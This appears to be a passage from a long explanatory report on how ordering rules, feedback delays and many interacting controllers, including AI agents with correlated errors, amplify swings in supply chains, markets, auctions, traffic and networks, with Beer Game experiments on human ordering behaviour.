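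Fixed ordering costs lead firms to order less often and in larger amounts. The effect on a supplier depends on when its customers order. Suppose twenty shops each sell an average of 10 units a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and each orders once every five days. The supplier receives orders for an average of 200 units a day. If four shops order each day, the standard deviation of the daily total is 13, the same as for the shops' combined daily sales. If the shops' ordering days fall at random, it is 90, and if they all order on the same day, it is 400. Lee and colleagues observe that firms commonly order at the same time because many run their planning software on the same monthly schedule. Some manufacturers receive more than 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week.

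Price changes have a similar effect. In an example from the same article, a retailer fills its stock to 100 units when the manufacturer's price is low but only to 30 when it is high. After a discount ends, the retailer orders nothing until its stock falls below 30. The manufacturer receives one large order and then none for several periods, while customers keep buying at their usual pace.

In each of these cases the retailer minimizes the cost of its own purchases, stock and shortages. Irregular orders also create costs for its supplier, such as overtime, spare capacity and express shipping, which the retailer doesn't count. Michna and colleagues make the general point that policies that are best for each member of a supply chain do not produce the best result for the whole chain.

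Because this explanation does not blame mistakes, Lee and colleagues recommend changing the arrangements between firms rather than training individual managers. During shortages, General Motors allocated cars to dealers according to past sales, so dealers gained nothing by inflating their orders. Some computer makers and retailers used contracts that limited how far a buyer could revise its plans. A buyer might submit a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, change it by up to 30 percent at 14 weeks, and change the new figure by up to 15 percent at 10 weeks, when the order became binding. Another approach is to let one firm do the forecasting and ordering for the whole chain, as Procter & Gamble did for nappies sold at Wal-Mart.

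Rational ordering is enough to cause amplification in the models, but this does not prove that managers order rationally in practice. Lee and colleagues accept that people also overlook goods they have already ordered. Both explanations can hold at once. For example, a manager may have good reason to raise an order by 16 units but raise it by 30 because they overlooked earlier orders.

### Which rhythms grow

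Any demand record is a sum of slow and fast waves, so we can test an ordering rule on one wave at a time. The four firms in the earlier example see only incoming orders and use five-week averages. If customer demand rises and falls by 1 percent over a five-week cycle, every five-week average is the same, so the targets never move and the factory's orders also vary by 1 percent. If the cycle lasts ten weeks, each firm multiplies the swing by 2.2 and the factory's orders vary by 23 percent. They vary by 8.5 percent with a 20-week cycle and by 1.8 percent with a yearly one. Two products with equally variable sales can therefore cause very different swings in factory orders if their sales cycles differ in length.

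Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*, used this method to test the order-up-to rule with three kinds of forecast. With exponential smoothing, the rule amplified waves of every frequency, so it must amplify any varying demand pattern. With a moving average, some waves passed through unchanged but none became smaller. In the third version, which the researchers describe as common among human schedulers, the firm adjusts its target by the full amount of the latest change in demand. For independent demand, this version has a bullwhip ratio of 5.

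They also ran the rules on 30 demand records from a consumer goods manufacturer. Orders varied more than demand every time. The ratio of order variation to demand variation was between 2.0 and 2.5 with exponential smoothing, between 1.6 and 2.0 with a moving average, and between 1.9 and 6.1 with the third version.

The order-up-to rule does not amplify with every forecasting method, although Dejonckheere and colleagues state the broader conclusion that it is guaranteed to. One exception is the best forecast for alternating demand, which gives a ratio of 0.30 in the earlier table. Another is a damped-trend forecast, which projects recent growth forward but assumes that it will fade. Arief cites a proof by Li and colleagues that an order-up-to rule using such forecasts can be equivalent to a rule that deliberately smooths orders.

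Longer lead times also do not always increase the swings in orders. Gaalman and colleagues, whose work Arief also summarizes, found that the effect depends on whether an unexpected rise in demand is followed by demand above or below its usual level. In the formula that Lee and colleagues derived, with the best forecast and a correlation of −0.5 between demand in one period and the next, the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 0.25 when delivery is immediate, 0.44 when it takes one period and 0.30 when it takes two. High and low periods partly cancel when the firm plans for several together.

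### Closing only part of the gap

A firm can also steady its orders by correcting more slowly. Under a partial-correction rule, it orders its forecast sales plus a fraction of the gap between its target and what it has in stock and on order. The usual order-up-to rule sets this fraction to 1.

A smaller fraction makes orders smoother but stock less predictable. Suppose a shop knows its average sales, sales in different weeks are independent, and L is 3. If the fraction is f, the variance of the shop's orders is f/(2 − f) times the variance of sales, and the variance of its stock is [3 + (1 − f)²/(f(2 − f))] times the variance of sales.

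| Fraction of the gap closed each week | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of orders / variance of sales | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Variance of stock / variance of sales | 3.00 | 3.33 | 4.29 | 7.26 |

Closing half the gap instead of all of it cuts the variance of orders by two-thirds and raises the variance of stock by only 11 percent. Closing a tenth instead of a quarter makes much less difference to orders but raises the variance of stock by 69 percent, so the shop needs more safety stock to avoid running out.

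Partial correction also works when the firm has to forecast demand. Dejonckheere and colleagues compared the usual rule with one that closes a quarter of the gap, using exponential smoothing and a three-period delivery time for both. For independent demand, partial correction reduced the bullwhip ratio from 2.43 to 0.42. It still amplified cycles longer than about 12 periods but shrank shorter ones. It made orders steadier than demand in 28 of the 30 demand records. After a lasting jump in demand, however, stock took considerably longer to recover.

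Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on costs. A factory that has to hire workers or restart machines whenever production changes may gain a lot from steady orders. The bullwhip ratio may matter little for a warehouse that can easily ship 80 boxes one day and 120 the next. Arief cites a demonstration that the ratio can be completely uninformative about a supply chain's costs.

Variance can also be a poor measure of the most damaging swings. *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* (Li and Dörfler, 2024) compares two ordering patterns after the same disturbance. One settles quickly and has the smaller total fluctuation, but it has a higher peak. Because warehouses and trucks have fixed capacities, Li and Dörfler propose judging an ordering rule by the largest swing that demand changes and forecast errors within given limits can cause.

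### From supply chains to business cycles

Amplification can also arise without demand forecasts. Helbing and Lämmer, in *Supply and Production Networks*, model firms that adjust production continuously in response to their stock. Let n be the difference between a firm's stock and its normal level, and q the difference between its production and its normal rate. Production then changes according to

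T × (rate of change of q) = −n/τ − β × (rate of change of n) − ε × q

T is the time the firm needs to adjust production. A small τ means that it reacts strongly to a stock gap, β is its response to stock that is rising or falling, and ε is the pull back toward normal production. A weight on a spring with friction follows the same equation. As long as β + ε is positive, the firm settles after a disturbance. But it amplifies cycles of some lengths if

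T > ε × τ × (β + ε/2)

Suppose T is four weeks, τ is one week, β is 0 and ε is 1. Each firm is stable, but a 13-week cycle in demand roughly doubles at every stage and is about 18 times as large after four stages. A four-week cycle shrinks to a ninth of its size at each stage. This is resonance, the same effect that makes a swing go higher when the pushes match its own rhythm.

A firm that tries only to hold its stock constant, with β and ε both zero, always amplifies some cycles. Raising β helps because a firm that responds to falling stock is in effect acting on a short-term forecast of its own stock. In the example, a β above 3.5 would end the amplification. Out-of-date stock figures have the opposite effect, equivalent to a negative β.

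In a whole economy, firms also buy from one another in circles, as when steelmakers buy machines from firms that buy their steel. Helbing and Lämmer extend the model to such networks with a dynamic version of Leontief's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. They find that most networks oscillate even when their individual firms, and straight chains of those firms, do not. If the firms tend to oscillate on their own, the swings in a network often grow.

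Growing order swings are one proposed explanation of business cycles. Booms and slumps could arise because firms separately adjust production to their own stocks. In the network model, every industry adjusts in the same way and the economy stays close to equilibrium. The model can therefore show that swings would start to grow, but not how large they would become or whether actual recessions begin this way.

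## Theory: what changes when many controllers act on the same quantity

Suppose several purchasing programs restock one shared store of goods. Each day, every program buys 2 percent of the shortfall in its stock figures, but the delays in those figures and in its deliveries add up to five days. One program alone is stable by a wide margin, because its gain times its delay is 0.1 and the stability limit is π/2, or about 1.57.

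Like the ten bathers sharing one valve, each program responds to the whole gap, so N programs have N times the loop gain of one. Up to three programs bring the stock back without overshoot, and a fourth introduces swings that fade. With fifteen programs, the product of gain and delay is 1.5, and the stock swings in cycles of about 20 days, each about 12 percent smaller than the one before. A sixteenth program raises the product to 1.6, and each swing is then about 5 percent larger than the last. The table gives the longest delay at which the stock still settles.

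| Number of programs | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest safe delay, in days | 79 | 15.7 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

### Adding agents or replacing them

The number of programs matters only if new ones add to the existing reaction. The loop gain stays the same if a new program replaces an old one of equal strength, or if each program corrects only its share, so that each of N programs buys 2/N percent of the shortfall a day. But designers need to know how many programs there are to set that share. If they each assume ten and there are really forty, the loop gain is four times what they intended.

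A simulation can assume either case without making the assumption obvious. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulate a market in which the price moves with the average order instead of the total, so a thousand traders move the price no more than ten do. This design is suitable for studying what happens when AI agents replace other traders, but it cannot show what happens when agents join a market whose depth does not increase to absorb their orders.

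### Why speed cuts both ways

Replacing people with software usually shortens the delay, which helps, but it often strengthens the reaction too. If one of the purchasing programs starts checking the stock every hour instead of every day, and still buys 2 percent of the shortfall at each check, its gain rises from 0.02 to 0.48 a day. The product of gain and delay stays at 0.1 if the delay also shrinks to a twenty-fourth of its old length. But if the goods still take five days to arrive, the product rises to 2.4 and this program is unstable even on its own. Faster checking makes the loop safer only if it shortens the slowest part of the delay, or if the engineers reduce the correction per check.

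The same tradeoff appears in Itkin's model of a regulator that punishes rule-breakers on the basis of old information. Doubling the steepness of the regulator's response halves the longest safe delay. That delay also depends on how many agents are ready to switch between breaking and keeping the rules, and agents switch fastest when the two groups are the same size. Other things being equal, a population with 10 percent rule-breakers tolerates a delay 2.8 times as long as an evenly split one.

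### Errors that do not cancel

Agents also act for reasons unrelated to the gap, such as a recent trend, a news story or a misreading. Ross and colleagues therefore divide each agent's action into a part proportional to the gap, which contributes to the loop gain, and a remainder, which acts as a disturbance. In a large population, the size of the total disturbance depends on whether the agents' remainders cancel.

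Let each of N agents have a remainder with variance s², and let r be the average correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum contains N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of r·s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. The table shows the variance of the average as a percentage of one agent's variance.

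| Number of agents | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| r = 0.1 | 100 | 19 | 10.9 | 10.09 | 10 |
| r = 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 50.5 | 50.05 | 50 |

A correlation of 0.1 between agents' errors is hard to notice when comparing two agents, but with 1,000 agents it makes the variance of their total error about a hundred times what it would be if the errors were independent. If each agent's order is typically off by 10 units, independent errors leave the total off by about 316 units, and errors with a correlation of 0.1 leave it off by about 3,180. The thousand agents average out their errors only as well as ten independent agents would.

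### How alike AI models are

Several research groups have measured how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

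The overlap can be greater in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

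Agreement rates like these can't be used as r in the formula, because they cover only the cases where both models were wrong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation directly on two-choice questions, using four small models that were already old. It was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with the cross-model correlation would be equivalent to 2.2. Going from five copies to forty did not change accuracy.

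Part of the similarity came from training models to give the answers people prefer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68 to 78 percent. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without an evident loss of accuracy. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other questions.

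Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. That implies a correlation r of nearly 0.5 between the models' remainders. The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models, but not significantly more alike in pairs from the same company.

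That estimate of r needs some care because the researchers averaged five answers per model before comparing, which removes much of the randomness that would make single decisions differ. The remainder is also not all error, since it includes sensible reactions to momentum or analysts' views. The link with capability comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, so the pairs are far from independent. The most capable of the seven, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is now well behind the leading models. If the trend continues, today's leading models are even more alike, but the experiment can't confirm that.

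Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted jobs, and measured each model's errors against human ratings. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, which would affect every model's measured errors. The researchers then simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen at random. Shared mistakes do not explain all of this difference, because good judges working independently would also agree about weak applicants.

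Buying models from several suppliers helps less than it seems to, because it removes the errors peculiar to one model but leaves those that come from the situation all the models face. In an example from Ross and colleagues, traders run out of cash at about the same time, whichever model they use, because they start with identical portfolios. Agreement also has benefits when the models are right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, it kept prices close to true value until misleading commentary reached every agent.

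### Two agents with conflicting targets

Agents can also disturb one another by pursuing different targets. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) study two agents in a radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. One agent protects customers who need fast responses by raising their quota of radio capacity when their data arrives late. The other saves energy by lowering the cap on total capacity when some capacity is idle. Each increase in the quota leads the energy agent to lower the cap, which in turn leads the first agent to ask for more quota.

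The outcome depends on the product of the two reaction slopes, much as the cobweb model's outcome depends on the ratio of the two elasticities. If the energy agent removes 0.8 units of capacity for each extra unit of quota, and the other agent adds one unit of quota for each unit removed, the product is 0.8. Each round of increases is then smaller than the last, and the process dies out. If the product is 1.2, each round is larger than the last until one agent reaches a limit.

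This arithmetic alone produces escalation in one direction rather than the swings of the cobweb model. The swings arise because late data makes each agent overshoot. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that a product above one, together with the delay, makes the balance point unstable and leads to a repeating cycle, but they only sketch the proof.

Their test used two simple rule-based agents and a simulated radio with 51 units of capacity. The cap stayed still when the first agent ran alone. When both ran, it moved over a range of 8.4 units on average after an initial settling period, and it moved again during a second rise in traffic in three of five runs. This movement may not show a conflict, because the energy agent might have moved the cap by itself, and the researchers report no run with that agent alone. Other customers on the network missed their speed target 40 percent of the time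 with both agents running and 55 percent of the time with only the first, so the conflict did not cause those misses.

The researchers then added an arbiter that checks each proposed change before it takes effect. It rejects changes that would push the total of the quotas above the cap, and it makes agents wait eight seconds, longer than the loop's delay, before changing the same setting again. The cap's range fell to 0.4 units, and other customers missed their target only 0.3 percent of the time. The customers the first agent was protecting did slightly worse than before. The waiting rule accounted for just 11 of the 548 rejections, so in this test the arbiter mostly stopped the agents from making incompatible demands.

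### Advertising bidders that chase one another

In an advertising auction, agents conflict even when their targets are identical, because one bidder's bid sets the price another pays. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) analyses bidding programs for second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each program sets its bids by multiplying its advertiser's valuations by a single number. It raises this multiplier while the ads it wins are worth more than it spends, and lowers it when they are worth less.

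Consider three bidders, A, B and C, and three ads. Each bidder values one ad at 2 and another at 1. A wins its favourite but pays C's bid for it, B pays A's bid, and C pays B's. As long as everyone wins only their favourite, the multipliers change at these rates:

- A: 2 − C's multiplier
- B: 2 − A's multiplier
- C: 2 − B's multiplier

All three are at rest when every multiplier is 2. If A's multiplier rises a little, B pays more and cuts its bids. C then pays less and raises its bids, which makes A pay more and cut its bids. An increase that travels around the ring thus returns as a decrease. The model has no explicit delay, but each multiplier takes time to adjust, and the three lags together act like a delay.

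In a ring of four, an increase in one bidder's multiplier comes back to that bidder as a further increase, and the bidders settle with every second multiplier high and the rest low. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders always settle if their multipliers stay bounded. In their simulations, rings of three and five kept cycling. With nine bidders in three linked rings, the multipliers followed a combination of two cycles that never line up, so the pattern never repeated exactly, although it remained fairly predictable.

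These markets were built to produce such behaviour. Each bidder competes only with chosen neighbours, the distribution of valuations never changes, and every program has a perfect model of what ads are worth and what rivals will do. If winners pay their own bids instead, the same programs always settle, with every multiplier at 1. Even when the bids cycle, each advertiser's average spending approaches its target as long as the multipliers stay within bounds, so an advertiser who looks only at the monthly total might never notice the cycle.

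### From cycles to chaos

Chaos is motion that never settles or repeats, and in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues found chaos in the same kind of bidding system (*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, 2026). They made the bidders imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit with three changing quantities that is a standard example of chaos.

Bidders mostly push one another's multipliers down, but the circuit also needs upward pushes. The construction therefore gives each main bidder a partner whose multiplier stays close to 3 minus the main bidder's. When the main bidder's multiplier rises, the partner's falls, so other bidders whose prices are set by the partner's bids pay less and raise their own multipliers. The construction also includes a carefully chosen range of items with minimum prices to reproduce the circuit's one nonlinear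 part.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that bidders can imitate any system in a class that includes this circuit, as closely as one likes. They have strong numerical evidence, but not a complete proof, that the imitation is also chaotic. In their simulation, small differences between two starting points doubled about every five units of time. They did not repeat the rigorous computer-assisted check that another researcher did for the original circuit.

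They do prove chaos for a much simpler market in which bids change in steps. Two bidders each value one item at 2 and the other at 1, and both start with the same multiplier, m. Each step multiplies m by e^(η(2 − m)), where η is the step size. When η is below 1, m settles at 2 if it starts nearby. When η is 1.1, m alternates between about 1 and 3. The table shows two runs with η = 1.5 that start with almost equal values of m.

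| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.18 | 0.54 | 4.83 | 0.07 | 1.25 | 3.85 | 0.24 | 3.36 | 0.44 | 4.55 | 0.10 | 1.71 | 2.64 |
| Start at 1.51 | 1.51 | 3.15 | 0.56 | 4.86 | 0.07 | 1.21 | 3.95 | 0.21 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 4.90 | 0.06 | 1.16 | 4.09 |

The proof covers step sizes above about 1.61. At that size, a bidder with a multiplier of 1 raises its bids fivefold in one step, which few advertisers would allow. Bidding below an item's value never helps a bidder in these auctions, so the programs could keep their multipliers at 1 or higher. The chaos then disappears, although large, predictable swings can remain. At a step size of 1.5, the multiplier alternates between 1 and 4.5.

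This chaos comes from a correction that is too strong for the interval between steps, not from the number of bidders. The two bidders start alike and stay alike, so they behave as one, and the researchers show that even a single bidder can become chaotic when it faces suitable minimum prices. The circuit construction doesn't depend on large steps, but it needs a far more artificial market.

Unpredictable bids do not necessarily make a market wasteful. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work by Gaitonde and colleagues and by Lucier and colleagues showing that closely related bidding rules guarantee at least half of the best possible "liquid welfare", a measure of total value that accounts for what advertisers can pay. The guarantee holds whether or not the bids settle. In simulations of the two-bidder example, average welfare and revenue were the same with and without chaos, but in the single-bidder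 example, both fell well below their best values once chaos set in.

### More commuters on the same two roads

In routing games, by contrast, population growth alone can bring chaos. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) models commuters who choose between two roads, each of which slows down as more people use it. The commuters learn by a standard method called multiplicative weights. Every day, each commuter's probability of taking a road shrinks by a small percentage, the learning rate, for each unit of travel time on that road the day before. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

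Let b be the share of traffic on the first road at equilibrium, where the two roads cost the same. For small learning rates, the loop gain near equilibrium is approximately

number of commuters × learning rate × b(1 − b)

when costs are in units such that one extra commuter on each road adds a total of 1 to their costs. The equilibrium is stable up to a loop gain of 2, the same limit as for a single controller that sees the current gap. If the roads are identical, b is one half. With a learning rate of 1 percent, the limit is then about 796 commuters. Cutting the learning rate to 0.1 percent raises it to about 8,000, so slower learning postpones the instability without preventing it.

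Beyond the limit, too many commuters leave the crowded road at once and crowd the other. If the roads are identical, they end up switching back and forth every day. With 25 percent more commuters than the limit allows, the split alternates between about 14–86 and 86–14, and the average cost is 50 percent above the best possible. With 50 percent more, the split alternates between 7–93 and 93–7, and the average cost is 74 percent above the best possible. As the population grows, the cost approaches twice the best possible. If the roads differ, a large enough population always produces chaos.

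The average share of traffic on each road still converges to b. A planner who checked only average traffic would conclude that the network was balanced, even though the imbalance made commuters worse off every day.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends these results to a much wider class of learning methods. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) covers agents that adjust their own learning rates, and *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) notes that chaos also survives when agents learn at different speeds. In all of these models, newcomers add their reactions to a system of fixed size, the same feature that made the sixteen purchasing programs unstable. If the roads widened in proportion to the number of commuters, travel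 times would depend only on how commuters split between the roads, and population would no longer affect the loop gain.

### How internet senders avoid the problem

Many computers send data over the same internet links, and each learns about congestion after a different delay. Engineers have found ways to keep such a system stable as it grows. *Global stability of the Rate Control Protocol (RCP)* (2018) analyses a design in which every sender uses a common rate, which rises or falls by a percentage that depends on total traffic. At equilibrium each of N senders gets 1/N of the link's target traffic, so a 1 percent cut in the rate reduces total traffic by 1 percent however many senders there are. On one link, the design is guaranteed to be stable, even when senders have different delays, if the rate responds weakly enough to total traffic. The limit on the response is tighter when the average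 delay is longer.

Senders can also do the scaling themselves. When controllers with different delays act on one quantity, a linear loop is stable if the products of each controller's gain and its own delay add up to less than π/2. Suppose each sender sets its gain to its share of the traffic divided by its own delay. Each product then equals the sender's share, so the products add up to 1, which is below π/2 however many senders there are and however much their delays differ. A sender can measure its delay by timing acknowledgements from the receiver. It doesn't need to count the other senders, because it can make its reaction proportional to its own sending rate, which falls as the link gets more crowded. *Global Stability Analysis for an Internet Congestion Control Model* (2009) cites early work on the stability of such networks by Johari and Tan, by Massoulié, and by Vinnicombe.

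The purchasing programs could time their deliveries in the same way, but each would also have to buy in proportion to its share of total purchases instead of responding to the whole shortfall. The method works only if the participants follow this rule. *Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025) shows that stability under long delays also depends on how much senders value extra speed and how steeply the network's charge for congestion rises. The paper's stability limits come from a simplified step-by-step model, in which the sending rate begins to alternate between a high and a low value once stability is lost.

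## Experiments with people: the Beer Game

The supply-chain formulas assume that every firm applies its ordering rule without mistakes. To see what people do in the same position, researchers use the Beer Distribution Game, a board game MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics.

### The rules

Four players run one supply chain as its retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player receives goods, fills incoming orders as far as stock allows, and decides only how much to order from the next player up the chain. The order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the goods take another two weeks to arrive, so a player waits at least four weeks, or longer if the supplier has run out. The factory has no capacity limit and waits three weeks for its own production.

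Each case of beer in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case the player owes but can't yet deliver costs $1 a week. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Everyone starts with 12 cases in stock. Customers buy 4 cases a week until week 5, when demand jumps to 8 and stays there.

For *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published as a journal article in 1989), Sterman collected the records of 48 games. The players were MIT students and business executives, who each put $1 into a pot for the team with the lowest cost. Sterman told them the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down stock at the end. He kept the 11 games whose handwritten records contained no serious errors. Teams with the largest swings tended to make the most errors, so the sample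 slightly favours the better teams. The table gives averages for those 11 games.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weekly order, in cases | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Week of the largest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |

Stocks ran out along the chain, and backlogs typically peaked between weeks 20 and 25 at about 35 cases per player. Then the delayed goods arrived, and stocks peaked at about 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30. A full swing lasted 21 weeks on average. Customers changed their buying only once, so the players produced the swings themselves.

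Teams' costs averaged $2,028, compared with $204 when a computer played all four positions using a simple ordering rule. The rule used only information that the players also had, but Sterman chose its settings by simulating this same game and keeping those with the lowest cost, so some of the tenfold difference comes from hindsight.

### Ordering the same goods twice

To find out how players decided, Sterman fitted this rule to each player's orders:

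order = expected incoming orders + a × (target − stock − b × goods on order)

Here a is the fraction of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and b is the share of goods on order that the player takes into account. Unfilled orders count as negative stock, and an order can't be less than zero. Both a and b are 1 in the order-up-to rule and in the computer's best settings. The players averaged 0.26 for a and 0.34 for b. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the goods they had on order. The fitted rule explained 71 percent of the variation in a typical player's orders.

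An example shows why a low b does so much damage. A factory manager sells 4 cases a week, wants 12 in stock and has none. Goods arrive three weeks after the manager orders them. Each week the manager orders 4 cases to replace sales, plus two-thirds of the shortfall in stock. A more careful manager follows the same rule but first subtracts any extra goods already on order from the shortfall. Both round their orders to whole cases.

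| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores goods on order: order | 12 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Ignores goods on order: stock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 27 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Counts goods on order: order | 12 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
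| Counts goods on order: stock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Over the first three weeks the factory needs 24 cases, 12 to replace sales and 12 to fill the shortfall. The careful manager orders exactly that, but the other manager sees the same empty warehouse each week and orders 36. By week 6 the second manager has 27 cases in stock and has stopped ordering. When stock is back at 12 in week 10, only one case is on its way, so stock keeps falling and the over-ordering starts again.

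When any controller acts this late, the stock never settles if a is above about 0.62. At the players' average of 0.26, the swings in a lone manager's stock would fade, but in the game each player passes them on to a supplier who may enlarge them.

Two of Sterman's teams show the effect of b. In the team called Grizzly, the factory manager had an a of 0.65 and a b of 0, which means ignoring the goods on order. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. In the team called Suds, the factory manager had an a of 0.35 and counted all the goods on order. The distributor's orders rose to 50, but the factory's rose by only 85 percent as much.

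After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew demand climbing to a peak of 12 to 40 cases and then collapsing. They blamed the customers for their results, and some refused to believe the true figures.

### Telling players what demand will be

Sterman's players had one good reason to over-order, since they didn't know whether demand would rise again. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that reason by telling 44 business students that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and leaving this written on a board throughout the game. Under these conditions, once stock is at the right level, the cheapest policy is to pass each incoming order up the chain unchanged.

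The students amplified it anyway. The variance of orders rose in 27 of the 33 steps from one player to the next. On average, players gave goods on order about 13 percent of the weight they gave stock, and none of the 44 weighted the two equally. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI players also amplify orders when they know the demand distribution.

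Another 44 students played the same game with a chart of all four players' stocks and backlogs on their screens. Customer demand was the same in every game and had a variance of about 7.

| Variance of orders | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own stock visible | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| Everyone's stock visible | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |

Nearly all the improvement was at the distributor and the factory. With the chart, 42 of the 44 players still underweighted goods on order. Croson and Donohue think the chart helped players at the top of the chain anticipate a customer's shortage and interpret the large order that followed. If so, firms should share the retailer's stock figures with the factory before they share the factory's with the retailer.

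The evidence that sharing helps is weaker than these averages suggest. Croson and Donohue reported a p-value of 0.028 for the overall reduction in variance, but a two-sided test gives 0.056. *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* repeated ten prominent experiments, including this one. *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) reports that sharing lowered the median variance by 14 percent among 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, which could easily be chance (p = 0.221), and by 36 percent among 224 students at the University of Wisconsin (p = 0.048). The original reduction was 24 percent.

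In both replications, a few players also placed orders so extreme that the averages are almost meaningless. At Wisconsin, average variance was four times as high with sharing as without it, although the median was lower. In *Response to Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”* (Croson and Donohue, 2022), the original researchers point out that some of the Texas students played from home, where they may have been less sure what their teammates knew. This explanation is a guess, since nobody randomly assigned students to home or classroom. The median fell in all three samples, so sharing probably helps, but by an uncertain amount.

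### Demand that never changes

Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, made the task about as easy as it can be. Customers bought 4 cases every week, the researchers announced this in advance, and every player passed a quiz on it. The chain started with no stock and the right amount on order, which is ideal when demand is certain. If all four players had ordered 4 cases every week, the game would have cost them nothing.

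The median team spent $9,151, excluding two of the ten teams as too extreme. A wholesaler on one of the excluded teams ordered 30,000 cases in a single week. Among the other eight teams, the factory's largest order averaged 215 cases.

Croson and colleagues suspected that players didn't trust one another to order sensibly, and called this coordination risk. Before anything in the game had changed, 72 percent of players had ordered something other than 4 cases, usually more. Several explained afterwards that they wanted a reserve in case a teammate made a mistake. But a player can build a reserve only by ordering extra, and since the supplier starts with no stock, the extra order puts the supplier into backlog.

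Other teams played with one change to the game. Some heard the best ordering rule read out to everybody, and some began with 12 cases of stock each.

| | Basic game | Best rule announced | 12 cases of starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical standard deviation of orders | 15.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Median share of goods on order counted | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Median team cost | $9,151 | $3,396 | $1,890 |

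Extra stock worked even though the players had received no advice. Holding those 48 cases for the full 48 weeks would cost $1,152, but in this game the extra stock saved far more than that. The saving depends on a backlogged case costing twice as much as a case in stock. For perishable or custom-made goods, a reserve might cost more than the swings it prevents.

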